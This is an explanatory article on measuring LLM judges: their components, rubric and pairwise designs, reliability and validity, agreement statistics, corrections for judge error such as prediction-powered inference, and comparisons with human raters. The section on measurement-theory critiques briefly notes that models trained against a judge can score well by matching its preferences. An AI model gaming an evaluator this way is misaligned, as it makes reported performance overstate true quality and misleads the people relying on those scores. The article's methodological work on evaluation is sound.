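# Measuring the Reliability and Properties of LLM Judges

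## What an LLM judge is and which of its properties are measured

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), together with its prompt and settings, that grades or compares the outputs of other models. Developers now use LLM judges to score models on benchmarks, filter training data and provide feedback during training. People can also assess outputs such as essays or advice, but they are slow and expensive. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words that an output shares with a reference text, so a good answer that uses different words can score poorly. A developer can switch an LLM judge from grading news summaries to grading code by rewriting its instructions.

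All of this depends on the judge's verdicts being right often enough, but a judge is a model and can make mistakes, like the models it grades. Researchers therefore test judges too, which they call meta-evaluation.

### The parts of a judge

Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs-as-Judges*, a survey of the field, describe a judge as a function with four inputs and three outputs:

(verdict, explanation, feedback) = Judge(type of judgment, criteria, item, reference)

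The item is the output to be graded, and each criterion is one stated requirement. The reference, usually an example of a good answer, is optional. In the judge's output, an explanation gives reasons for the verdict ("the summary omits the date"), while feedback suggests how to improve the item ("add the date").

Working software needs a few more parts. Inspect is an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), and its documentation page on judges, UK AISI's *Model Grading*, lists them: a grading model, a prompt template with slots for the question, the answer and the criterion, instructions about the output format, and a search pattern that extracts the verdict from whatever text the model returns. An invented prompt of this kind might read:

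```
Question: How long does cooked rice keep in the fridge?
Answer to grade: About two weeks, if the box is sealed.
Reference answer: Three to four days.
Criterion: The answer allows no more time than the reference.
Give your reasons in a sentence or two. Then end with
"GRADE: PASS" or "GRADE: FAIL" on a line of its own.
```

The judge might return:

```
The answer allows two weeks, but the reference allows four days
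at most, so the answer goes over the limit.
GRADE: FAIL
```

The pattern keeps the last line, and the software records a fail. Small choices in this setup can change a score. If a developer names no grading model, Inspect by default has the model under evaluation grade its own work. Most providers' default settings also leave some randomness in the output, so a borderline answer can pass on one run and fail on the next.

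Sometimes the pattern cannot find a verdict in the judge's output. Under UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, Inspect leaves such items out of the average, so a run with one correct answer, one wrong answer, one scoring error and one unreadable verdict has a reported accuracy of 50%, based on two items. Other software handles unreadable verdicts worse. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) ran debates between pairs of judges, and their code recorded a vote for response A whenever it could not read a first-round verdict. Accuracy rose by as much as 0.317 between the first round and the last, but the code kept no record of unreadable verdicts, so the researchers could not tell how much of the rise came from debate.

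When several judges grade the same item, the set-up needs a rule for combining their verdicts. Inspect uses the panel's majority verdict. An unreadable verdict doesn't count as a vote, but the number of votes needed for a majority stays the same. The multi-grader in OpenAI's *Graders* also combines several graders' outputs into one score.

A published result about "GPT-4 as a judge" is therefore about one model inside one such assembly. The choice of model alone can change accuracy greatly. On LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately tricky comparisons, Yang and colleagues measured accuracies of 46.3% for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and 90.0% for GLM-5.1.

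### Pointwise, pairwise and rubric-based judging

A pointwise judge grades one response alone, as in the rice example. A pairwise judge compares two responses to the same request and picks the better one, or declares a tie if the prompt allows it. Pairwise judging works well when the differences are too small for a five-point scale to capture. However, a bad response can win if the other is worse, and the order of the responses can affect the choice (position bias).

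Li and colleagues warn that scoring responses separately and comparing them in pairs are not interchangeable, even though a pair of scores implies a preference. A judge may give response A a 5 and response B a 4, then choose B when comparing them side by side. It may also prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C.

A rubric is a list of criteria, often with weights or a description of what earns each score, and it can be used with either set-up. Some rubrics describe each step of a scale from 1 to 5. Others are checklists, with a yes or no for each item and a total at the end. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 use a checklist to decide whether short science answers contained each of ten claims. Checklists make a judge easier to test because each item has its own right answer.

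### Three properties claimed for Auto-J

In 2023 most evaluators did only one job, so a model that compared two responses could not score one alone. Many also gave a score without explaining it. *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2023) presented Auto-J, a 13-billion-parameter judge meant to be general, flexible and interpretable. Auto-J is Llama 2, an open model, trained further on judgments that GPT-4 had written.

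Generality meant coverage of many kinds of request. The developers defined 58 scenarios, from summarization and exam questions to planning and email, and wrote 332 criteria for them. For testing they collected 24 pairs of responses per scenario, 1,392 in all, with human preferences. A judge scored a point on a pair only if it gave the same verdict in both orders and that verdict matched the human one. Auto-J managed this on 55.0% of pairs, against 62.3% for GPT-4 and 42.7% for ChatGPT. (With ties allowed there were three possible verdicts, so 50% is not the chance level.)

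Auto-J covered many kinds of task but did not judge them all equally well. Its agreement ranged from 38.9% on exam questions to 61.7% on functional writing such as emails. Results for single scenarios would be too imprecise to mean much, because with 24 pairs the standard error is about ten percentage points. Auto-J was also tested on the same scenarios it was trained on, so the experiment did not measure how well it would judge a kind of task it wasn't trained on.

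The judge was flexible in that one model could do both pairwise and single-response judging, depending on the prompt, but users could not set the criteria. When the developers included the scenario's criteria in the judge's input, the trained model often just paraphrased them, so they removed the criteria and let the model learn them from GPT-4's example judgments.

Auto-J was considered interpretable because it wrote a critique along with each verdict. GAIR's project page, *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment*, describes a test in which GPT-4 compared critiques from several models with ChatGPT's. Auto-J's critiques won 73.7% of their comparisons, and GPT-4's own won 58.2%. Li and colleagues suspected that Auto-J's critiques won more because of their clear layout than their content, though human annotators also favored Auto-J.

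Whether a critique is preferred over others is a weak test of its quality. In one of the paper's showcase examples, Auto-J criticizes a grilled salmon recipe for lacking specific cooking times, then quotes the recipe's cooking times in the next sentence. Writing critiques also didn't improve the model's verdicts, since a version that gave only verdicts agreed with people about equally often. A judge's explanations therefore need to be tested separately from its verdicts.

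### Criteria and formats set by the user

*Prometheus* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2023) trained a 13-billion-parameter judge to score responses against a rubric supplied by the user. The training data covered 1,000 rubrics, each describing what earns each score from 1 to 5. The judge receives the instruction, the response, a rubric and a reference answer that deserves a 5. It writes feedback, then a fixed marker, then the score. On 45 rubrics, its scores had a correlation of 0.897 with those of human evaluators, compared with 0.882 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

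Prometheus 2 extended this to pairs. Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024), in *Prometheus 2*, define the two tasks as follows:

- Pointwise: (instruction, response, reference, criterion) → (feedback, score from 1 to 5)
- Pairwise: (instruction, response m, response n, reference, criterion) → (feedback, m or n)

The criterion is now an input, so the same response can correctly receive a 5 under one criterion and a 2 under another. Praetor, a 7-billion-parameter judge for English and Chinese, makes that input optional. Leng, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained it on examples with and without criteria, and with and without references. If the user supplies no criteria, the judge writes its own before grading.

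With these judges, flexibility came to include adherence, which is whether the judge applies the criterion in the prompt and answers in the format the prompt specifies. High correlations with human scores do not show that a judge applies the criterion, because a judge that ignored it and scored general quality would still correlate well wherever good responses tend to be good in every respect.

Kim and colleagues report that models not trained in evaluation often failed to produce output from which they could read a score. To compare the judges fairly, they reran each model until it gave a score. This is reasonable for a study of scoring, but it means the published figures exclude format failures.

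Each property can be restated as a question with a measurable answer.

| Property | Testable question | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Generality | Are verdicts right on many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones? | Agreement with reference labels, task by task |
| Flexibility of protocol | Does the judge work both pointwise and pairwise? | Agreement in each set-up, and conflicts between them |
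| Adherence to criteria | Does the verdict follow the stated criterion and nothing else? | Change in verdict when the criterion, or the relevant part of the response, changes |
| Adherence to format | Does the output have the requested form? | Strict format compliance (share of outputs in exactly that form); valid-verdict rate (share of expected verdicts that a parser recovers) |
| Interpretability | Are the stated reasons correct, and did they produce the verdict? | Comparison with human reasons; experiments on faithfulness (how far an explanation states what in fact produced the verdict) |

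A reference label is the verdict that testers treat as correct. It may come from experts, a majority of ordinary raters, or the way the testers built the item.

### Reliability and validity

An LLM judge's verdicts can contain both random and systematic error, a distinction that *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) takes from measurement theory in the social sciences. Random error makes repeated measurements disagree, which harms reliability. A judge is reliable to the extent that it gives the same verdict when nothing relevant has changed. Systematic error pushes measurements in the same direction every time and harms validity, which is how far a verdict measures what it is supposed to measure.

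A judge that passes everything is perfectly reliable but worthless, because its verdict doesn't change when it should. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by testing judges with two kinds of edit. Some edits leave the correct verdict unchanged, and invariance is the share of these after which the judge's verdict stays the same. Others reverse the correct verdict, and sensitivity is the share of these after which the judge's verdict changes. In the rice example, changing "two weeks" to "fourteen days" should not affect the verdict, while changing it to "three days" should turn the fail into a pass. The judge that passes everything has an invariance of 1 and a sensitivity of 0.

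The researchers asked seven judges whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, and set the decision thresholds so that invariance was at least 0.90. Invariance was 0.945 and sensitivity was 0.319, so the judges missed about two thirds of the changes that mattered. A looser threshold would have caught more of them but made the judgments somewhat less stable. Overclaiming is also hard to grade, so the result may not apply to easier criteria. It still shows that stability alone is poor evidence of validity.

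Agreement between LLM judges does not show that their verdicts are correct, because judges can share a mistake. In *SciIntBench* (2026), a benchmark on research integrity, two LLM judges reached the same decision on 96.3% of 20,548 responses. The researchers separately checked how often each judge returned a readable verdict, and had three people label 1,000 of the responses.

*A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) documents such a case. The study concerned false assertions in a system of several cooperating models, but its judge had to flag any statement incompatible with the facts, so when a model reported a teammate's error, the judge counted the reporting model as having made one. Three capable judges reproduced the invalid result under the same scoring rule. The fault was in the question the judges were given, so a stronger model would have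 repeated the error just as consistently.

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) proposes comparing a judge with people only after the judge has proved consistent across prompt variations, and treats a reliability coefficient above 0.7 as acceptable. The order makes sense, since a judge that contradicts itself cannot be right both times. The cutoff is more doubtful because, as Zhu points out, such coefficients rise with the spread of quality among the graded responses, so the same judge can score above or below 0.7 depending on the test set. A related coefficient, for internal consistency, was 0.522 for Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts and 0.523 for the error-free reference labels, so it did not distinguish the judge from a perfect one.

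Researchers use terms such as "reliability" loosely. Yang and colleagues, for example, count accuracy as part of it. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, note that statisticians commonly call agreement with a gold standard "validity" and agreement with another rater "reliability".

### Measuring agreement with reference labels

Suppose experts grade 200 answers, passing 160 and failing 40. An LLM judge grades the same answers and passes 150 of the 160 that the experts passed and 20 of the 40 that they failed.

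| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts pass | 150 | 10 | 160 |
| Experts fail | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 170 | 30 | 200 |

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the experts' verdicts, (150 + 20) / 200 = 85%. The true positive rate is the share of good answers that the judge passes, 150 / 160 = 93.75%. The true negative rate is the share of bad answers that the judge fails, 20 / 40 = 50%. Balanced accuracy is the mean of these two rates, about 71.9%.

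Cohen's kappa asks how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The experts pass 80% of the answers and the judge passes 85%. The judge's accuracy is also 85%, by coincidence. If the two graded independently at those pass rates, they would both pass an answer 0.80 × 0.85 = 68% of the time and both fail it 0.20 × 0.15 = 3% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 71%, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71), or about 0.48.

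A judge's accuracy can be high just because most of the answers it grades are good. If 80% of the answers are good, a judge can let through half of the bad ones and still be 85% accurate. A judge that passed every answer would be 80% accurate, with a balanced accuracy of 50% and a kappa of zero.

The mix of answers matters more than one might think. Here is the same judge, with the same two error rates, on test sets of different composition:

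| Share of good answers | Accuracy | Kappa | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71.9% | 0.44 | 71.9% |
| 80% | 85.0% | 0.48 | 71.9% |
| 95% | 91.6% | 0.33 | 71.9% |

Kappa depends on how evenly the cases are split between categories, so it does not correct for an unbalanced test set. Shankar and Bangdiwala give two tables with the same 85% agreement. Kappa is 0.70 in the first, where the raters use the two categories about equally often, and 0.32 in the second, where most cases fall into one category. Comparing kappas from different studies therefore requires checking the category split in each.

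*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser et al., 2025) argues on these grounds that balanced accuracy should decide which judge to use when the aim is to compare how often models misbehave. In one of its cases, 8.3% of responses broke a safety rule. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and correctly passed 85% of the harmless responses, while judge B caught 57% and passed 92%. B has the higher accuracy (0.90 to 0.85), but A has the higher balanced accuracy (0.81 to 0.75). In 100,000 simulated choices among three judges, selecting by balanced accuracy identified the best judge for ranking models 75.2% of the time, against 67.5% for accuracy. The problem largely disappears in pairwise judging, because either response can be the better one and so the labels are roughly balanced.

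Collot and colleagues also reject kappa, since correcting for chance has no purpose when the truth is known. But the truth is often unknown, and when the reference labels come from people who disagree among themselves, kappa is still useful for comparing judge-human agreement with human-human agreement on the same items.

Balanced accuracy is also limited because it gives the two kinds of error equal weight, which few users would. A missed safety violation may do far more harm than a false alarm, while in an exam a wrongly failed answer may matter more. Reporting both error rates lets readers choose their own weights. It also shows whether a judge tends to err in one direction, which a single figure can hide. In Zhu's test of Claude Haiku 4.5, the judge erred on 4.72% of checklist items, and nearly every error raised a score. It credited answers with 10.4% of the claims they lacked, but overlooked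 only 0.1% of the claims they contained. An evaluator who knows both rates can look for the checklist lines at fault and correct the final score for the judge's errors.

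## What statistical theory says about an imperfect judge

The judge in the 200-answer example has a true positive rate (TPR) of 93.75% and a true negative rate (TNR) of 50%. We can use these two rates to convert the judge's pass rate into an estimate of the pass rate experts would have given, even for answers no expert has seen.

### Correcting a judged pass rate

Suppose the judge grades a large new batch of answers. It passes good answers at a rate of TPR and bad ones at a rate of 1 − TNR, so overall:

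judged rate = true rate × TPR + (1 − true rate) × (1 − TNR)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (judged rate + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges.

The example judge would pass 50% of the answers from a model with no good answers and 93.75% of those from a perfect model. If it passes 70% of model A's answers, the true rate of good answers is (0.70 − 0.50) / (0.9375 − 0.50), or about 46%. If it passes 75% of model B's answers, the true rate is about 57%. The raw scores understate the gap between the models, at 5 points instead of about 11, because the judge compresses true rates of 0 to 100% into a range of 50 to 93.75%.

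The denominator, TPR + TNR − 1, is called Youden's J. It equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one, so it is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes good and bad answers equally often. The difference between two models' judged rates is the true difference multiplied by J, which is 0.44 here.

Raw scores can be too high or too low. This judge overstates true rates below about 89%, because it mistakenly passes more bad answers than it fails good ones, and understates higher rates.

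*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same relationship to convert a limit on a model's true failure rate into a limit on its judged failure rate. With the example judge, a true limit of 20% becomes a judged limit of 15%, because the judge misses half of the bad answers and wrongly fails a few good ones.

### Why uncertain error rates widen the interval

The experts found only 40 bad answers, so the TNR of 50% is a rough estimate, and the real figure could easily be 40% or 60%. Lee and colleagues carry this uncertainty through to the corrected rate. Writing p for the judged rate and θ for the true rate, the variance of the estimate is approximately:

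[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × TNR(1 − TNR)/m₀ + θ² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ ] / J²

Here n is the number of answers the judge grades, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of bad and good answers that people have labeled. The first term shrinks as the judge grades more answers, which is cheap, but the other two shrink only with more human labels. Dividing by J² makes all three terms larger, by about five times in this example.

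Say the judge grades 10,000 of model A's answers. If the developer knew the judge's error rates exactly, the 95% interval would be 46% plus or minus 2 points. With error rates estimated from the 200 labeled answers, it is plus or minus 20 points. About 95% of the variance comes from the 40 bad answers, so labeling more bad answers would help most. Lee and colleagues give a rule for dividing the labels, which here suggests about 110 bad answers and 90 good ones. That would narrow the interval to about 13 points either way. (The extra bad answers must not be picked because the judge failed them, since that would distort the TNR.)

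Lee and colleagues tested the method on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous models' responses. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials. But they were 18 to 27 points wide on average, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

If the experts had instead graded 200 random answers from model A and ignored the judge, the interval would have been only 7 points either way. Lee and colleagues' formula implies that a judge with equal TPR and TNR needs both to exceed about 85% before the corrected estimate can be more precise than one from human labels alone, even with unlimited judge verdicts. At 90%, the judge helps only when the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough to help, though Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker judges.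 GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

The correction is therefore most attractive when one set of labels can serve many models.

### When the judge's error rates depend on the model

Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains unbiased when the share of good answers changes, as long as TPR and TNR stay the same. This would allow a developer to measure a judge's TPR and TNR once and reuse them. However, they warn that response length, style or the type of prompt may affect the judge's error rates.

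Suppose models A and B are both right half the time, but B's wrong answers are more persuasive, so the judge's TNR is 50% for A and 40% for B. The judge passes 72% of A's answers and 77% of B's. A developer who corrects both pass rates using A's error rates estimates accuracy at 50% for A and 61% for B, so B appears to lead by 11 points when the two are equally accurate. Sampling error in a shared TPR and TNR is less dangerous because, as long as J is positive, it changes the size of a corrected gap but not which model is ahead.

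*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case in which the correction made things worse. The study compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark with known correct answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate.

| Estimate of Gemma's lead, in points (95% interval) | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
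|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Corrected, shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Corrected, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |

Both judges graded Qwen's answers much more accurately than Gemma's. Mistral Large's J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. Because of this difference, the shared correction gave the wrong model a large, apparently certain lead. Separate corrections gave intervals too wide to use.

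Checking first whether J differs between the models can miss the problem. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the intervals for the difference in J included zero. Even so, the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind with one judge and 5.7 points behind with the other, and both intervals excluded a tie. Fiedler recommends reporting both error rates, with intervals, for every model compared, and making a weaker claim when the rates differ between models. This requires human labels for each model, which removes much of the saving.

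*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes a version of its method in which TPR and FPR (the false positive rate, 1 − TNR) can vary between groups of outputs. Lee and colleagues similarly suggest using separate error rates for groups such as short and long responses. Grouping helps only if the groups capture whatever is misleading the judge.

### Prediction-powered inference

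Another approach is to skip the two error rates and measure the judge's average error directly. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for machine-learning predictions in general. People label a small random sample of a model's answers, the judge grades those and many more, and the estimate is:

mean judge verdict on the unlabeled answers + mean of (human label − judge verdict) on the labeled answers

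In the 200-answer example, the judge passed 85% and the experts passed 80%, so the correction is −5 points. If the judge passes 84% of another 10,000 answers from the same model, the corrected estimate is 79%. This correction works whatever mistakes the judge makes, provided the labeled answers are a random sample from the same source as the rest.

The 5-point correction doesn't carry over to another model. Applied to model A, whose judged rate was 70%, it gives 65%, while the error-rate formula gives 46%. If TPR and TNR have stayed the same, 46% is the better estimate. If the developer has labels for model A, prediction-powered inference is safer, because it doesn't assume that the judge's error rates are the same across models. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) treats the two methods as answers to the same problem and, according to Fiedler, found a refined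 version of prediction-powered inference more precise for pass/fail verdicts.

That refinement is *PPI++* (2023). The original method could give wider intervals than the human labels alone when the predictions were poor. PPI++ adds a weight, λ:

human mean + λ × (judge mean on unlabeled answers − judge mean on labeled answers)

Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. The best value for the example judge is about 0.55, which makes the estimate as precise as one from 263 human labels. This 85% accurate judge therefore adds the equivalent of 63 human labels to the original 200, even if it grades a million answers.

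On Fiedler's biology questions, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead, giving 14.9 points with one judge and 13.7 with the other when the true lead was 4.8. Both confidence intervals excluded a tie, and one also excluded the true value.

### The limit on how many labels a judge can save

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that the number of human labels a judge can save depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. Even with unlimited judge verdicts, an unbiased method using n human labels gives an estimate no more precise than one from n / (1 − ρ²) human labels alone.

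The paper's main theorem shows that if a judge is no more accurate at grading than the graded model is at the task, ρ² is at most one half. Such a judge can reduce the number of labels needed for a given precision by at most half.

A good model makes few mistakes, and the judge's own errors are at least as common. Suppose 950 of 1,000 answers are good and the judge is also right 95% of the time. The judge then makes 50 errors, as many as there are bad answers, and how much it helps depends on which answers it gets wrong.

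| The judge's 50 errors | Value of each human label |
|---|---|
| 50 good answers failed | 1.90 |
| 25 good answers failed, 25 bad answers passed | 1.29 |
| 50 bad answers passed | 1.00 |

In the best case, the judge fails every bad answer but also 50 good ones. Every pass is then correct, but half of the 100 fails are wrong, and only a person can tell which. In the worst case, the judge passes everything, so its verdicts add no information.

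The general argument is about how much uncertainty remains after the judge's verdict. Let b be the model's true pass rate, and r the probability that an answer is good given the verdict. The variance of the true labels is b(1 − b) before the verdict and r(1 − r) on average after it. Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge is no more accurate than the model, the remaining variance is at least (1 − b)/2. As a fraction of the original variance, that is 1/(2b), which is at least one half because b cannot exceed 1. So the judge removes at most half of the variance.

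The theorem assumes that labels and verdicts are pass or fail, that the human labels are correct, and that the labeled answers are a random sample. It also assumes that the estimator is unbiased and doesn't use the content of the prompts. The judge must agree with the human labels at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers are good. If the judge instead makes only a fraction ε as many errors as the model, the limit rises to 2/ε. The example judge errs on 15% of answers and the model it grades errs on 20%, so the limit is 2.67, but the actual figure was only 1.32.

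On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, Dorner and colleagues found a factor above two only when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbot responses, the factor stayed below two for all six models when GPT-4 was the judge. Letting Llama 3.1 405B give probabilities instead of firm verdicts on MMLU raised the factor a little, but it remained below two for the stronger Claude 3.5. Those models are long out of date, but the theorem depends on how the judge compares with the model it grades, so it still applies to better judges if the models they grade improve as fast.

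The theorem's limit is too high to matter when grading is much easier than answering. For example, a judge with a reference answer might err on 1% of answers from a model that fails 40% of the questions, and the limit would be 80. The theorem is most restrictive when a judge grades a model at least as capable as itself, without a reference answer or other aid.

### Repeated votes remove random error but not shared error

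Asking the judge several times and taking the majority verdict reduces only some errors. If a judge has an independent 80% chance of being right each time it grades an answer, the majority is right 90% of the time with three votes and 98% with nine. But a judge can also be 80% accurate because it is always right on 80% of the answers and always wrong on the rest, and then extra votes don't help. On answers that the judge has only a 40% chance of grading correctly, voting lowers accuracy, to 27% with nine votes.

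Using different models as judges helps to the extent that they make different mistakes. A panel of k judges whose errors have an average correlation of c is worth about k / (1 + (k − 1)c) independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine judges, which makes them worth 2.18 votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth less than 2.6 votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, 5.1% of the total, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

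*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined cases where Jev Choice, a decision model tested as an alternative to LLM judges, was confidently wrong according to the reference labels. The LLM judges gave the same wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts, and the median of three LLMs did so in 82 of 84 cases. Some of the labels may themselves be mistaken, since a bad label would make a confident, correct answer look wrong. But if the labels are right, a panel of these judges would have corrected almost none of these errors.

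Errors that a judge shares with the models it grades also distort rankings more than random errors do. Dorner and colleagues simulated a judge that gave the correct MMLU answer 60% of the time and a random wrong one otherwise, and it ranked the models almost perfectly. Llama 3 70B was 79% accurate, but using its answers as the answer key put the top ten models badly out of order. This key marks a model wrong for correctly answering a question Llama missed and right for repeating Llama's mistake. On two-option questions, if several models correctly answer every question the judge gets right and some that it gets wrong, the judge ranks them in exactly the reverse of their true order.

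### The critique from measurement theory

All these results treat the human labels as the truth. Chehbouni and colleagues argue that researchers have adopted LLM judges before establishing that either the judges or the human labels measure what they should. They review existing work, without new experiments, and question four assumptions: that judges can stand in for human raters, are capable evaluators, can be used at scale, and are cheap.

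Researchers usually support the first assumption by showing that a judge's scores correlate with human scores. The correlation is convincing only if the human scores are sound and the judge was asked the same question as the human raters. Studies that use SummEval, a benchmark of human-rated summaries, often fail the second condition. SummEval's annotators rated fluency, meaning the quality of individual sentences, from 1 to 5 while comparing five summaries. One later study gave its judge a different definition and a scale from 1 to 3. Another kept the definition but described the lowest score as "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder, and a third gave no definition.

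On capability, Chehbouni and colleagues cite evidence that LLMs apply a different version of the criterion from the one stated and confuse qualities such as fluency and relevance. On scale, they object that the same judges, or closely related ones, now help to train models and then test them, so a model can score well by matching the judge's preferences. On cost, they compare LLM judges to Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks that researchers praised as cheap and scalable before the quality of its data declined. They add that the savings may deprive crowdworkers of their income.

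Defenders of judges can reply that vague criteria spoil human ratings too, and that the remedy is to write better criteria and collect better labels. They can also point out that the corrections above only require someone to have measured the judge's errors on the task, even if the judge is a poor substitute for a person. For mathematics problems with known answers, the correct label doesn't depend on raters' opinions. Chehbouni and colleagues themselves accept that properly used judges could make long, interactive evaluations more practical and spare people from labeling traumatic material.

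The objection about scale is harder to answer. Training a model against a judge rewards outputs that the judge wrongly passes, so the judge's true negative rate can fall below the value measured before training. A correction that uses the earlier value then overstates the model's performance. Subjective tasks such as detecting hate speech are also a problem, because people disagree for good reasons and there may be no single true label from which to calculate an error rate. Lee and colleagues assume that such disagreement is absent or already resolved.

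Theory also cannot supply a judge's error rates, which can vary widely with the subject and the model being judged. In Fiedler's study, Mistral Large had a J of 0.52 on Qwen's mathematics answers and 0.09 on Gemma's biology answers. Finding this difference required comparing its verdicts with known answers for each subject and model, because its prompt and overall score would not have revealed it.

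## Comparisons with human raters

Most published figures on the quality of LLM judges measure how often the judge agrees with people who graded the same outputs. Researchers then compare this rate with how often the people agree with each other. If two experts choose the same response 80% of the time, a judge that matches an expert 80% of the time is doing about as well as another expert would.

### MT-Bench and later tests

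The best-known early result comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories such as writing, math and coding. One asks for a travel post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite with every sentence starting with the letter A. The researchers collected about 3,000 expert votes on pairs of answers and a similar number of votes from Chatbot Arena users. They showed the judge each pair in both orders and counted a win only if the same answer won both times. GPT-4 agreed with the human votes more than 80% of the time, the same rate at which people agreed with each other.

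*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) recounts that similar results for search engines led some researchers to suggest that human judges may no longer be needed.

Choosing between two chatbot answers is partly a matter of taste, so a judge's mistakes are hard to tell from differences of opinion. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) instead used trivia questions with reference answers. Three human raters each agreed with their majority verdict about 98.5% of the time. Eleven LLM judges and two string-matching rules graded nine models' answers to 400 questions. The best judge, Llama 3 70B, scored 8 points below the human raters on Scott's pi, a chance-corrected measure of agreement similar to kappa. Even judges with excellent agreement gave some models scores up to 5 points away from the human score.

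A rule that only checked whether the answer contained the reference text agreed with people much less often than the best LLM judges did, but it ranked the nine models almost exactly as people did (a rank correlation of 0.99). A grader that is too strict with every model gives scores that are too low but still ranks the models correctly. Agreement on single verdicts, scores and rankings therefore each needs separate evidence.

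### Raw agreement and kappa for 21 judges

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They collected about 541,000 judgments in March and April 2026. The items were 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench and two other sets: JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, and RewardBench, which pairs chosen with rejected responses. Here are seven of the judges:

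| Judge | Raw agreement, MT-Bench | Kappa, MT-Bench (rank) | Kappa, JudgeBench (rank) | Repeatability, MT-Bench | Position bias, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.511 (1) | 0.841 (2) | 0.977 | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.489 (2) | 0.875 (1) | 0.958 | 0.004 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.465 (5) | 0.283 (20) | 0.954 | 0.057 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 0.457 (7) | 0.606 (9) | 0.932 | 0.083 |
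| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.5% | 0.437 (14) | 0.578 (12) | 0.988 | 0.125 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 82.8% | 0.430 (17) | 0.715 (5) | 0.888 | 0.020 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 0.406 (18) | 0.289 (19) | 0.992 | 0.192 |

Raw agreement on MT-Bench was between 79% and 85% for all 21 judges, close to the 2023 figure for GPT-4. Kappa was 33.8 to 41.3 points lower, with an average gap of 38.6 points. The average gap was about 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench.

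Norman and colleagues attribute the gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro's 84.9% raw agreement on MT-Bench and its kappa of 0.511 to chance agreement, but this can explain only part of it. They put chance agreement at about one third, which would give a kappa of 0.77. Chance agreement would have to be 69% to give 0.511. Ties are the likelier cause. The raw figure leaves out every comparison that the human rater called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them. If so, a kappa of 0.511 corresponds to agreement on only about two thirds of all comparisons. A developer comparing agreement figures would therefore need to know how each study treated ties.

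A judge's rank also depended heavily on the benchmark. In the full rankings, Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, a fall of 15 places, though the abstract gives the largest shift as 14. Minimax M2.7 rose from 17th to fifth. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 stayed in the top four on all three benchmarks.

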